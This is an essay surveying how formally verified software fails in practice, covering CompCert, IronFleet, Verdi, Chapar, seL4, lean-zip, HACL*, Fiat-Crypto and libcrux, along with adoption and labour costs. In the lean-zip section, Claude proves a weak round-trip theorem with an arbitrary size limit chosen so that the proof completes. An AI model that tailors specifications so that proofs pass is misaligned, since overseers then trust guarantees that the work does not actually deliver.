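Testing a compiler takes a large supply of programs and a way to know what each one should do. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared compilers with one another so that they didn't have to work out the right answers themselves. Their tool, Csmith, generates a random C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables. Several compilers translate the program, and every compiled version should print the same number. If one differs, the majority is probably right, since the team never saw two unrelated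 compilers produce the same wrong answer.

This works only if each random program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice that it leaves to the compiler, so a carelessly written program can give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith therefore builds its programs piece by piece, tracking what each piece may read or change and where each pointer may point. If a new piece might use a pointer to a variable that no longer exists, Csmith discards the piece and tries another. It also inserts small functions that check the numbers before any arithmetic that might overflow.

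In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

Many of the bugs occurred because the compiler wrongly checked the condition under which an optimisation is correct. For example, a compiler may shorten `(x == c1) || (x < c2)` to `x < c2` if c1 is less than c2, because x = c1 then implies x < c2. One version of LLVM did this to `(x == 0) || (x < -3)`. It compared 0 and −3 as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which turns −3 into 4,294,967,293, so the check passed even though 0 is not less than −3. When x is 0, the original condition is true and the shortened one is false.

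CompCert had a similar bug, but in a part that nobody had proved correct. Version 1.6 for PowerPC gave 0 for the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which should always be 1 because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. This bug and five others like it were in CompCert's front end, which reads the C program and works out the types. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover the type conversions involved.

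Two more bugs came from CompCert's definition of PowerPC assembly language. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The definition left out this limit, so the proof could not expose the error. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. The team also made CompCert itself crash a handful of times.

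"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to test compilers. It reported no errors in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, but some there in every other compiler tested. By early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only one of these compilers for which Csmith could not find a program that compiled incorrectly, after about six CPU-years of trying. Csmith's programs did not cover all of C, as they contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or pointers to functions.

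### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. The computers agree on the data by following a protocol, which programmers often get wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and then tested it with faulty networks and disks.

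"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. None were in the protocols, though the search lasted more than eight months. Eleven were in or just beneath the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who can see the effect of an event can also see its cause. Its proof assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its programmers used UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. The researchers broke the guarantee as follows:

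1. Client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers A's first message again, and a server puts "NA" back.
4. Client C, using that server, sees "Reply" but finds "NA" where the request should be.

Verdi could lose data in a crash, which such a system is meant to prevent. After every 1,000 operations it saved a new copy of its data to disk, but it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between those two points would lose both copies.

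Another Verdi bug was in code generated from a verified function. The function lists the operations that a slow server has missed. It calls itself once for each operation, and every call takes up memory until the later ones have finished. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof was right about which list the function returns, but it did not cover the function's memory use.

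The worst tool bug was in the program that built IronFleet. It stopped reading the verifier's output at the line giving the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that line could show zero errors, with the crash reported further down. The build program would then accept any code, even code that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet came with mismatched libraries that made the prover crash. Unlike in Lean's Collatz case, the bug was not in the part that checks proofs.

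The researchers also looked for a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code so that the server no longer ignored repeated requests. The modified code still passed verification. If the network repeated a message telling the server to add 1 to a counter, the server could now add 2. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They knew that the specification did not cover repeated requests, replied that applications could handle them, and added a comment to the code explaining this. The released server did ignore repeats, but only because a programmer had written code that the specification did not require.

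The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically totalled a few hundred lines, a tiny part of each system's trusted base, so they are a good place to concentrate testing. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

### The attack on lean-zip

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a compression library used in countless programs, that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean ran the project with Claude, which had no special training in proving theorems, and gave it little guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved this theorem for every compression level and any data smaller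 than 1,073,741,824 bytes:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Claude chose a size limit that was large enough to complete the proof but unrelated to compression. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

The lean-zip theorem does not establish that lean-zip compresses anything, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers decompression only of data that lean-zip itself compressed, so it does not cover the data an attacker would send.

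In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes setting another Claude agent to attack the lean-zip library over a weekend in April 2026. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered files to find inputs that crash it. They ran lean-zip nearly 106 million times in about 19 hours.

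The agent found two faults, both involving the same unchecked file size. A ZIP archive contains a header that gives the size of each compressed file. lean-zip's archive reader, which no proof covered, passed this size to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and stop.

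An even larger claim exposed a fault in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but it did the addition in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, the sum was

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

Lean's runtime reserved 23 bytes and copied data past the end of them. Attackers can often use this kind of error to take over a program. Every version of Lean before the fix had the error. The Lean (2026) release notes of April 14 record the fix and new checks that turn similar overflows into crashes.

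Both faults were outside the proofs, although the blog post's title suggests that a proof had failed. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, partly because Lean prevents most such errors even in unverified programs. The attack hardly tested the theorem, because fuzzers of this sort look for crashes and memory errors and might well have missed a decompressor that silently returned the wrong data.

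### Defects in seL4

seL4 has a much longer record of use than lean-zip, and the seL4 project runs hundreds of tests on every change, some of them on proved code.

The most serious recent defect was in an unproved version of seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), published in July, a malicious virtual machine on a 64-bit x86 processor could make the kernel run code of the attacker's choice. The attack required help from the program that manages the virtual machine, so an attacker who controlled only the virtual machine, as the HACMS red team did, could not have carried it out.

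Two other defects fixed in that release also affected verified versions. On some 32-bit ARM systems, a program with enough rights could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory no longer in use, because the kernel did not check for this. The other defect could let one thread overwrite a value that another had left in a processor register. Neither defect contradicts the proofs, which assume that cache operations work correctly and that registers are switched correctly between threads.

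The project's claim that proved code has had no functional-correctness defects since 2009 is therefore true in a narrower sense than a customer might expect. The cache crash was present in every earlier release, including versions proved not to crash if the proof's assumptions hold. An earlier cache fault could let a program that bypassed the cache read the old contents of memory the kernel had cleared. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) acknowledges that this fault broke functional correctness in one sense.

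Extending the proofs has been a good way to find such defects. Several of the fixes in version 16 came from work on the mixed-criticality proofs. Errors in code without a proof can last a long time. One error in the x86 code for virtual machines let some programs crash the system and survived from version 4 to version 13. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) credits Mathieu Mirmont of the company Neutrality with reporting and fixing it. With version 17, the seL4 Foundation announced an audit that had strengthened all the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover.

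### Classifying the faults by layer

None of the faults contradicted a theorem, but they arose in quite different layers:

| Fault | System | Layer | Inside or outside the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result from a signed comparison | CompCert | Front end | Outside: unproved code |
| Number too large for its instruction | CompCert | Definition of assembly language | Outside: the definition was wrong |
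| Repeated message restores old data | Chapar | Network code | Outside: the proof assumed a reliable network |
| Crash destroys saved data | Verdi | Disk code | Outside: unproved code |
| Long list exhausts memory | Verdi | Code generated from a proved function | Outside: the proof did not cover memory use |
| Repeated requests permitted | IronFleet | Specification | Outside: the specification did not forbid them |
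| Failed verification reported as success | IronFleet | Verification tool | Outside: there might be no proof at all |
| False file size exhausts memory | lean-zip | Archive reader | Outside: unproved code |
| Data written past the reserved space | lean-zip | Lean's runtime | Outside: part of the trusted base |
| Cache operation crashes the system | seL4, including verified versions | Hardware interface | Outside: the proof assumed correct cache handling |
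| Virtual machine takes over the kernel | seL4 on x86 | Virtualisation code | Outside: unproved version |

### How much a clean test record is worth

Testing verified code also tests much of the trusted base beneath it. CompCert's optimisations passed a severe test of this kind. In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM. GCC 4.5.0 mistranslated about 54 of every million programs. If CompCert had been equally unreliable, the chance that a million programs would reveal no errors would have been about e⁻⁵⁴, or less than one in 10²³.

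LLVM 2.8 is a tougher comparison, because it mistranslated only about two programs per million. At that rate, testing a million programs would reveal no errors about 14% of the time. But the six CPU-years spent testing CompCert probably covered many millions of programs, since the whole experiment on 21 compiler versions took only about 2.3 years of processor time. LLVM's developers reached their low error rate partly by fixing bugs that Csmith found, but Csmith never found any in CompCert's optimisations. Fonseca and colleagues explain such results by arguing that proved code can violate its intended property only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools have a matching flaw that hides it.

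This is much weaker evidence about a whole system, because an error in any layer can make the system fail. How much a proof helps depends on where the errors would otherwise have been. Of the 225 GCC and LLVM bugs with a known location, 215 were in the middle end or the back end, which produces the machine code. CompCert's proof covers most of the equivalent code, so it addresses most of these bugs, although Csmith's focus on optimisations exaggerates the share found in those two parts.

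Distributed systems are a much less favourable case for verification. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, three of which are in wide use. Only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, so even perfect proofs of the protocols would have left about 98% of the bugs in place. Another 390 were in data storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked.

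Even these shares can overstate the protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose which layer to target. The 156-byte archive, for example, stopped lean-zip before the verified decompressor received any data.

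## Verified cryptographic code in browsers and operating systems

Most people who browse the web now run formally verified code. To open a secure connection, a browser and a server have to agree on a secret key, encrypt the traffic and check that nobody has altered it. A few short functions perform these steps, and since 2017 browser and operating system makers have replaced some of them with versions that have machine-checked proofs. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues estimated that their verified code was used for about half of the secure connections that browsers opened worldwide.

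### The three properties

Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *HACL∗*, counted 11 security flaws that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, had disclosed in its basic algorithms between 2016 and late 2017. Six were memory errors, three leaked secrets through timing and two gave wrong results in arithmetic. Researchers now prove a property against each kind:

- **Memory safety.** The code never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it.
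- **Secret independence, or "constant time".** Neither the branches that the code takes nor the memory addresses that it uses depend on secret data.
- **Functional correctness.** The specification here is the published standard for the algorithm.

Secret independence rules out some ordinary shortcuts. A general-purpose multiplication routine may return 0 immediately when an input is 0. If that input depends on a secret key, anyone who can time the routine learns something about the key.

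None of the three properties implies that the algorithm itself is hard to break. Cryptographers study that separately.

### How Curve25519 code can lose a carry

Curve25519 is a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. All its arithmetic is modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that only the remainder after division by p matters. Such numbers are too long for a processor's 64-bit words, so programmers usually split each one into five pieces:

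x = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄

Each piece normally needs 51 bits, which leaves 13 bits of its word free. Carrying is slow, so the code uses this spare room to add two numbers piece by piece and carry later. A piece below 2⁵¹ can be doubled 13 times and still fit in its word.

Eventually the code has to carry, moving whatever exceeds 51 bits in one piece up to the next. There is no piece above x₄, and each unit carried out of it is worth 2²⁵⁵, which leaves a remainder of 19 modulo p, so the code adds 19 to x₀ instead. The same method works in decimal for remainders modulo 97. Since 97 = 100 − 3, each hundred counts as 3, so the remainder of 1,234 is 12 × 3 + 34 = 70.

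Suppose an addition leaves the following values, with x₂ and x₃ both 0:

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the addition | 2⁵¹ − 1 | 5 | 2⁵¹ + 3 |
| After carrying from x₀ up to x₄ and back round | 2⁵¹ + 18 | 5 | 3 |
| After carrying out of x₀ again | 18 | 6 | 3 |

A programmer who thinks one round of carrying is enough will stop at the second row and keep only the lowest 51 bits of each piece. That gives x₀ = 18 and x₁ = 5, which loses the carry and makes the result wrong by 2⁵¹.

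Random tests will rarely expose this mistake. It appears only when the top piece overflows, which happens about half the time, and x₀ is one of the 19 largest of its 2⁵¹ possible values. The chance is about one in 240 trillion per test, so at a million tests a second the first failure would take about seven and a half years on average.

Some real bugs occur far less often. Adam Langley of Google describes one in *A shallow survey of formal methods for C code* (ImperialViolet, 2014). The 32-bit version of his own widely copied Curve25519 code left out a final reduction, so it gave the wrong output for the 19 numbers from 2²⁵⁵ − 19 to 2²⁵⁵ − 1. The probability that a random 255-bit number is one of these is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁶. Somebody noticed the error many years later, apparently by reading the code, and Langley thinks it was harmless.

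Attackers can exploit other arithmetic bugs because they can choose the inputs. An attacker can look for an input that triggers a bug only if a certain bit of the key is 1, send it, and see whether the connection fails. Repeating this reveals the key bit by bit. gfverif, a project to verify such arithmetic, cites four researchers who exploited a carry bug in OpenSSL this way.

A proof attempt exposes the lost carry immediately. After one round of carrying, one can prove only that x₀ is below 2⁵¹ + 19. The next step requires it to be below 2⁵¹, so the proof cannot continue.

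### HACL*: proving a fast program against a short one

Researchers at Inria and Microsoft Research wrote HACL* in F*, a programming language whose types can include logical conditions. They added each algorithm in four steps:

1. They turned the published standard into a short specification. For SHA-256, which computes a fingerprint of a file, 25 pages of text became 70 lines.
2. They wrote a fast version in Low*, a restricted part of F* that resembles C.
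3. F* checked the fast version against the specification, using the automatic prover Z3 and hints from the programmer.
4. A translator called KreMLin deleted the proofs and turned the rest into readable C.

The third step needs a link between pieces and whole numbers. A function called eval provides it by computing the sum given above for x. For addition, the condition to prove is then roughly:

if no piece overflows its word, eval(add(a, b)) = eval(a) + eval(b), modulo p

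The programmer has to prove that no piece overflows wherever the code calls `add`, and this is how the proof rules out lost carries.

For secret independence, HACL* gives secret numbers a type of their own. Code can turn a public number into a secret one but not the reverse, and it cannot divide secret numbers or branch on them. To compare two secrets, it calls a function that returns a mask m, which is all ones if they are equal and all zeros if not. It can then choose between a and b without branching:

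result = (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m)

The processor does the same work whichever value it keeps. The underlying theorem compares two runs, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does, but here the attacker sees every branch and every memory address. The theorem does not cover power consumption, or processors on which multiplication takes longer for some numbers.

The 2017 version of HACL* had 801 lines of specification and about 23,000 lines of code and proof, which produced 7,225 lines of C. Its trusted base is larger than that of a proof in Isabelle or Coq because F* accepts Z3's answers without rebuilding the proofs, and users must also trust KreMLin and the C compiler. A later library, EverCrypt, combines HACL* with verified assembly code.

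### Fiat-Crypto: deriving the program from a formula

HACL*'s programmers decide how to split the numbers and write the fast code themselves. Erbsen and four colleagues at MIT wanted to avoid repeating that work for every algorithm. They point out that an earlier proof of multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 needed 27 times as many intermediate claims as one modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, even though both used the same method.

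Their system, Fiat-Crypto, starts from general algorithms that they proved correct once in Coq. One is the trick with 19, which works for any modulus of the form s − c:

(a + s·b) mod (s − c) = (a + c·b) mod (s − c)

The rule holds because the two expressions in brackets differ by b·(s − c), a multiple of the modulus, and so leave the same remainder. Setting s = 2²⁵⁵ and c = 19 gives the rule for Curve25519, and s = 100 and c = 3 gives the decimal example.

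An algorithm that works on lists of any length would be far too slow, so Fiat-Crypto carries out in advance every step that depends only on the chosen modulus and layout. If both numbers have three pieces, for example, a loop that adds two lists becomes three separate additions. The result is a plain sequence of arithmetic operations, much like the code an expert would write by hand.

Another stage, also proved correct, works out how large each intermediate result can get. If two inputs can each be as large as 2³¹, their sum can reach 2³², which is just too big for a 32-bit word, so the sum gets a 64-bit word. If the second input can be no larger than 2³⁰, 32 bits are enough. The final code has no branches or table lookups that could depend on a secret. Users have to trust Coq, the C compiler, and a simple program that prints the result as C.

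The Fiat-Crypto team produced competitive code for 80 different moduli, including the first fast verified code for P-256, which was then the most widely used curve. But HACL*'s developers note in *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) that Fiat-Crypto concentrates on the core arithmetic, whereas HACL* covers complete algorithms.

Amazon took a third approach and proved existing code correct. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* (2021) describes proofs of memory safety and functional correctness for the production code of an encryption algorithm and a fingerprint function in AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library. Harrison (2025) describes another library, s2n-bignum, for arithmetic on large numbers. Its developers wrote the code and the proofs together.

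### Adoption from 2017 to 2026

- November 2017: Firefox 57 included HACL*'s Curve25519 code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had announced it in September and believed that no other major browser had verified cryptography.
- January 2018: The developer of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, announced in *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations* that it now used HACL*'s Curve25519 code on 64-bit machines.
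- March 2018: Google released Chrome 65. According to Erbsen and colleagues, Chrome has used Fiat-Crypto's code since that version, through Google's library BoringSSL. Android and most of Google's servers use BoringSSL too.
- May 2018: Firefox 60 added HACL*'s code for encrypting and authenticating messages, as a later post by Mozilla records.
- March 2020: WireGuard became part of the Linux kernel. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, confirms that Linux uses code from HACL*.
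- April 2025: Protzenko, one of HACL*'s developers, announced that Python had taken in 15,000 lines of verified cryptography. It reached users in Python 3.14 that October.

The most recent work covers algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, chiefly ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. In May 2026 Apple published proofs that its code for both follows the standards. The code is part of a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, and the proofs took more than 50,000 steps in Isabelle. They revealed that an early version of the ML-DSA code was missing a step. In rare cases this let a number exceed its expected range, and the code gave a wrong result without reporting an error. The bug closely resembles the lost carry, and Apple says its existing tests would not have caught it.

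Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Lean proofs, partly written by AI agents, for ML-KEM code that is in test versions of Windows. Another ML-KEM program, written in assembly, has proofs of correctness and of protection against timing leaks. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* reports that this program is as fast as unverified code and that the messaging service Signal is preparing to use it.

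### Why cryptography was the exception

Cryptographic functions are small. HACL*'s developers needed about a person-week for each of the simpler algorithms and several person-months for those with large-number arithmetic. Because every computer on a network has to compute the same result, the functions also change little, and a proof stays useful for years. Bernstein (2017), who designed Curve25519, gave its simplicity much of the credit for the verified code in Firefox.

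Simplicity was not enough on its own. In 2014 Langley tried several verification tools on Curve25519 code and could not get even 20 lines into it. AdaCore's *Using SPARK to prove 255-bit Integer Arithmetic from Curve25519* (2019) shows that by May 2019 a different author could prove what Langley had wanted to, and more, with one of the same tools.

Standards bodies had already published exact descriptions of these algorithms, with sample inputs and outputs for testing a formal version. Operating systems have nothing comparable, so the seL4 team had to write its own specification. The standards' samples can still miss mistakes. HACL*'s developers noticed that the usual ones for SHA-256 omit some message lengths that can expose errors, such as 55 bytes.

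Verified code was also fast, which early verified kernels were not. Zinzindohoué and colleagues measured the time for one Curve25519 key computation on an Intel processor, using C code without hand-written assembly:

| Code | Compiler | Processor cycles |
|---|---|---|
| HACL* | GCC | 154,580 |
| Libsodium | GCC | 162,184 |
| OpenSSL | GCC | 358,764 |
| TweetNaCl, written to be short | GCC | 2,108,716 |
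| HACL* | CompCert | 980,692 |

Part of HACL*'s speed came from the proof. The team had based its code on Langley's 64-bit code, which carried more often than necessary. The team proved that it could remove the extra carries, which saved about 3,400 cycles. In Firefox, the new code did 19,500 of these computations a second, up from 15,100. HACL* was still slower than the best hand-written assembly code, by a factor of up to 5.7 for some algorithms.

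Users gave up verified compilation for speed, as the last row of the table shows. Compiling with CompCert would have removed GCC from the trusted base, but the code would have run six times slower, mainly because CompCert lacked 128-bit numbers. *The Last Mile* (2019), by other researchers, confirms that HACL* can match the fastest unverified C code, but only with an unverified compiler.

Finally, companies could adopt verified code one function at a time. A verified function takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs as the one it replaces, so the rest of the browser could stay the same. Project Everest, the collaboration behind HACL*, aimed to build verified replacements for all the secure-communication software behind HTTPS (*Project Everest*, 2025). The adoptions listed above, however, are only of cryptographic algorithms, and Amazon's researchers wrote in 2021 that complete verified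 libraries were still not widely used.

Piecemeal adoption leaves gaps between verified and unverified code. BoringSSL, for example, uses a hand-written function to compute extended greatest common divisors. Fiat-Crypto contains a verified version of the same algorithm, but *GCD* (2026) warns that there is no formal link between the two, so a later change to BoringSSL's version could introduce an error without anyone noticing.

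### Faults in libraries advertised as verified

By 2026 HACL* had grown to 245,000 lines of F*. Bhargavan, one of its original authors, reports that in nine years the team twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C code that adapt the library to different machines.

Bhargavan is now chief research scientist at Cryspen, a company whose library libcrux combines HACL* code, newer partly verified code and unverified code that connects them. On February 5, 2026, Nadim Kobeissi's security company, Symbolic Software, reported a series of flaws in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs, in a post titled *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*. According to the post, Cryspen had advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

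Some were serious. hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter that returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages, so it reused numbers that must never repeat under the same key. This reuse can let an attacker read or forge messages. Another fault, which somebody else had reported in November 2025, made libcrux give different results on different machines and caused decryption failures in Signal.

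Bhargavan replied on February 12 that the bugs in libcrux were in unverified parts, that its documentation listed what was proved, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also acknowledged that Cryspen had no proof that its code stays constant-time after compilation.

The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen CE Labs, described two errors in the ML-KEM specification and a false statement in a proof. One error was in a rounding formula. ML-KEM stretches a number x of d bits to the range from 0 to 3,328, and the standard's formula, rounded down, is:

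(3,329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

The specification had 1,664 in place of 2^(d−1). With d = 1, the standard's formula turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665, but the specification's formula turned them into 832 and 2,496. With d = 11, the two formulas agree on most inputs, including 0, so the post slightly overstates the error when it claims that they disagree on every input for each d that ML-KEM uses.

The program itself used the right formula, so a completed proof would have exposed the mismatch. But the build settings made F* accept the relevant proofs without checking them, along with the false statement that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. Symbolic Software found no automatic test that ever turned on the full check, although Cryspen's status page listed both parts as verified.

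Bhargavan was right that the flaws that could harm users were in unverified code, and neither specification error made the running program wrong. But Cryspen had called code verified when nobody had checked its proofs, which is a more basic failure for a customer than a gap in a specification. The revised *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 faults, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

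The two companies also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software (2026) complains that Cryspen rejected its fixes, called its disclosures irresponsible, blocked its account and then copied the fixes without credit. The complaint about credit is at least partly out of date, because a security advisory by Cryspen (2026), last changed on February 27, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells security reviews and released a rival to hpke-rs in May.

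Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified code and found the same kinds of gaps between proved and unproved parts. He thought Amazon handled them better because it documented what the proofs left out and ran the proofs as part of its automatic tests.

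## Labour costs and markets for verified kernels and compilers

Kernels and compilers take far longer to verify than cryptographic functions, and replacing a kernel or compiler affects all the software that depends on it. The seL4 and CompCert teams both published their labour costs, but records of who uses seL4 and CompCert are much less complete.

### What seL4 cost

Published figures for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different work. Klein and colleagues break the total down as follows:

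| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, libraries and methods | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| **Total in 2009** | **22.7** |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Fast message path | 0.4 |
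| Machine code | 2 |
| Model of how capabilities are distributed, with its proof | 2 |
| **Total by 2014** | **31.2** |

The figure of 11 person-years covers only the two refinement proofs. Adding the specifications and the general tools gives 20.5, which people often round to 20, and adding the kernel itself gives 22.7. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, gives a total of about 25 for the whole project. It has no breakdown, so the difference from 22.7 may just be rounding. Most of the 2009 figures are rough estimates, whereas the team counted its later work on security week by week.

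The 2009 seL4 proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio rises to 27 without the 1,200 lines of boot code that the proof did not cover. By 2014 the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications for roughly 10,000 lines of C. The ratio had doubled, partly because the team had proved more theorems about the same kernel.

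A second team could reuse the general tools, and Klein and colleagues estimate that it would need 8 person-years for a similar kernel, including 6 for the proof. A standard formula that predicts effort from program size gives 4 person-years for building seL4 without special assurance. If both estimates are right, a verified kernel would take only twice as much labour as one built without special assurance, but the 8 person-year figure is a forecast by people who wanted others to adopt their methods.

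### Cost per line of code

Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line, which works out at about $3.1 million in total, or $139,000 per person-year. They compare this with certification under the Common Criteria, the scheme that replaced the Orange Book. An industry rule of thumb, they report, is $1,000 per line for the second-highest of its seven levels. The first row of this table applies their labour rate to the conventional estimate:

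| Way of building the kernel | Cost per line |
|---|---|
| Conventional development, no special assurance | $64 |
| A second verified kernel, as the team forecasts | $127 |
| seL4, including research and tools | $362 |
| Common Criteria level 6, by rule of thumb | $1,000 |

The team originally gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, which Klein and colleagues call an embarrassing typo. The error raised the apparent cost of conventionally certifying seL4 from $8.7 million to $87 million.

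Even the corrected comparison probably overstates seL4's cost advantage. The seL4 team chose the $1,000 benchmark themselves and cite no data for it. The $1,000 also covers a Common Criteria certificate, which a government customer can demand, while the $362 paid for design and proof but no certificate. However, seL4 has a formal link between its design and its code, which even the top Common Criteria level does not require. The figures are good evidence that a proof of a small kernel can cost about as much as high-end certification or less, but they are too rough to show that it costs a third as much.

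CompCert took less labour. When it was first published in full in 2009, it had 42,000 lines of Coq and had taken about 3 person-years. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give 100,000 lines and 6 person-years in *CompCert*, and a 2018 paper repeats those figures.

About 5,900 of CompCert's original 42,000 lines were the compiler's own algorithms, so each person-year produced nearly 2,000 lines of verified compiler. seL4 produced about 380 lines of C per person-year, or 635 excluding the work on general tools. At the seL4 team's labour rate, CompCert's algorithms would have cost about $71 per line. The comparison is loose because a line of Coq often does more than a line of C, but the structure of the programs also helps explain the gap. Each CompCert pass is a separate function with its own proof, typically 1,500 to 3,000 lines long including the specification, whereas almost every operation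 in a kernel reads and changes the same data.

### Why small changes can be expensive

That shared data also makes a kernel proof expensive to maintain. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes cost:

| Change to seL4 | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| New call that combines existing calls, a day to write | Less than a quarter of a month |
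| Redesigned scheduler queues | 9 months |
| Reply capabilities, less than 5% of the code | About 1 year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, several months to write | 1.5 to 2 years |

Reply capabilities are the most striking case. When a program sends a request to another, the kernel gives the receiver a capability that lets it answer once, then deletes the capability after use. Before this feature was added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, because both operations are safe only if many preconditions hold. With reply capabilities, ordinary message passing did both, so the team had to prove those preconditions on many new paths through the code. Where some didn't hold, the team had to prove special cases or change existing invariants, and a changed invariant has to be proved again for the whole kernel. Updating the proof took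 17% of the original proof effort.

The scheduler change had a similar effect. The new scheduler no longer leaves waiting threads in its queues, so every queued thread can run. This property is simple to state, but nearly all the kernel code that deals with scheduling had to maintain it.

The number of proof obligations can grow faster than the specification. If a kernel has 100 operations and each must preserve 150 invariants, there are 15,000 combinations to check. Doubling both numbers makes 60,000. The work can grow more slowly, because automation handles many of the combinations. When the team added interrupts and address spaces, it changed 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37%. Repairing the proof took about 32% of the time already spent on verification, roughly in proportion to the new code. The effort a change requires seems to depend less on its length than on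 how many invariants it disturbs.

These costs make developers slower to adopt improvements. In 2014 the team had a version of the message path that took 188 processor cycles, but the verified version still took 227. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but it depended on the type of processor and kept changing, so redoing the proof brought diminishing returns.

Carmakers are among the customers who most need seL4's mixed-criticality version, but its first correctness proof came about nine years after an apparent early form was used in the HACMS quadcopter. Proofcraft has published no figure for the labour.

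Klein and colleagues point out that verified code saves labour because it needs no fixes for implementation bugs. Users still have to install updates. The audit of unproved code for version 17 led to security fixes, and according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Anthropic had reported some of the problems. That version also changed the kernel's interface, so programs that use the interface directly had to be updated.

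### Who uses CompCert

The German company AbsInt has sold CompCert since 2015 under a licence from Inria. The compiler's best-documented customer is MTU Friedrichshafen, which makes diesel engines. Some of these drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants, so that operators can still control and cool the reactor if the grid fails.

In *CompCert*, Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) explain why MTU gave up its previous compiler for engine control software. New compiler bugs kept appearing, and engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code. If a supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could pay the supplier to check whether bugs in later versions also affected the old one, or pay to test a newer version thoroughly, but both options were expensive.

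To switch to CompCert, engineers had to write the functions that respond to interrupts in assembly code, because CompCert did not accept the old compiler's special notation for them. They also used Astrée, a program that looks for every possible runtime error, because CompCert's theorem covers only source programs free of such errors. MTU then had to qualify the compiler, that is, show that it was reliable enough for safety-critical work. It relied on the proof for the main translation, on tests for the unproved preprocessor, and on the checking tool Valex for the final steps.

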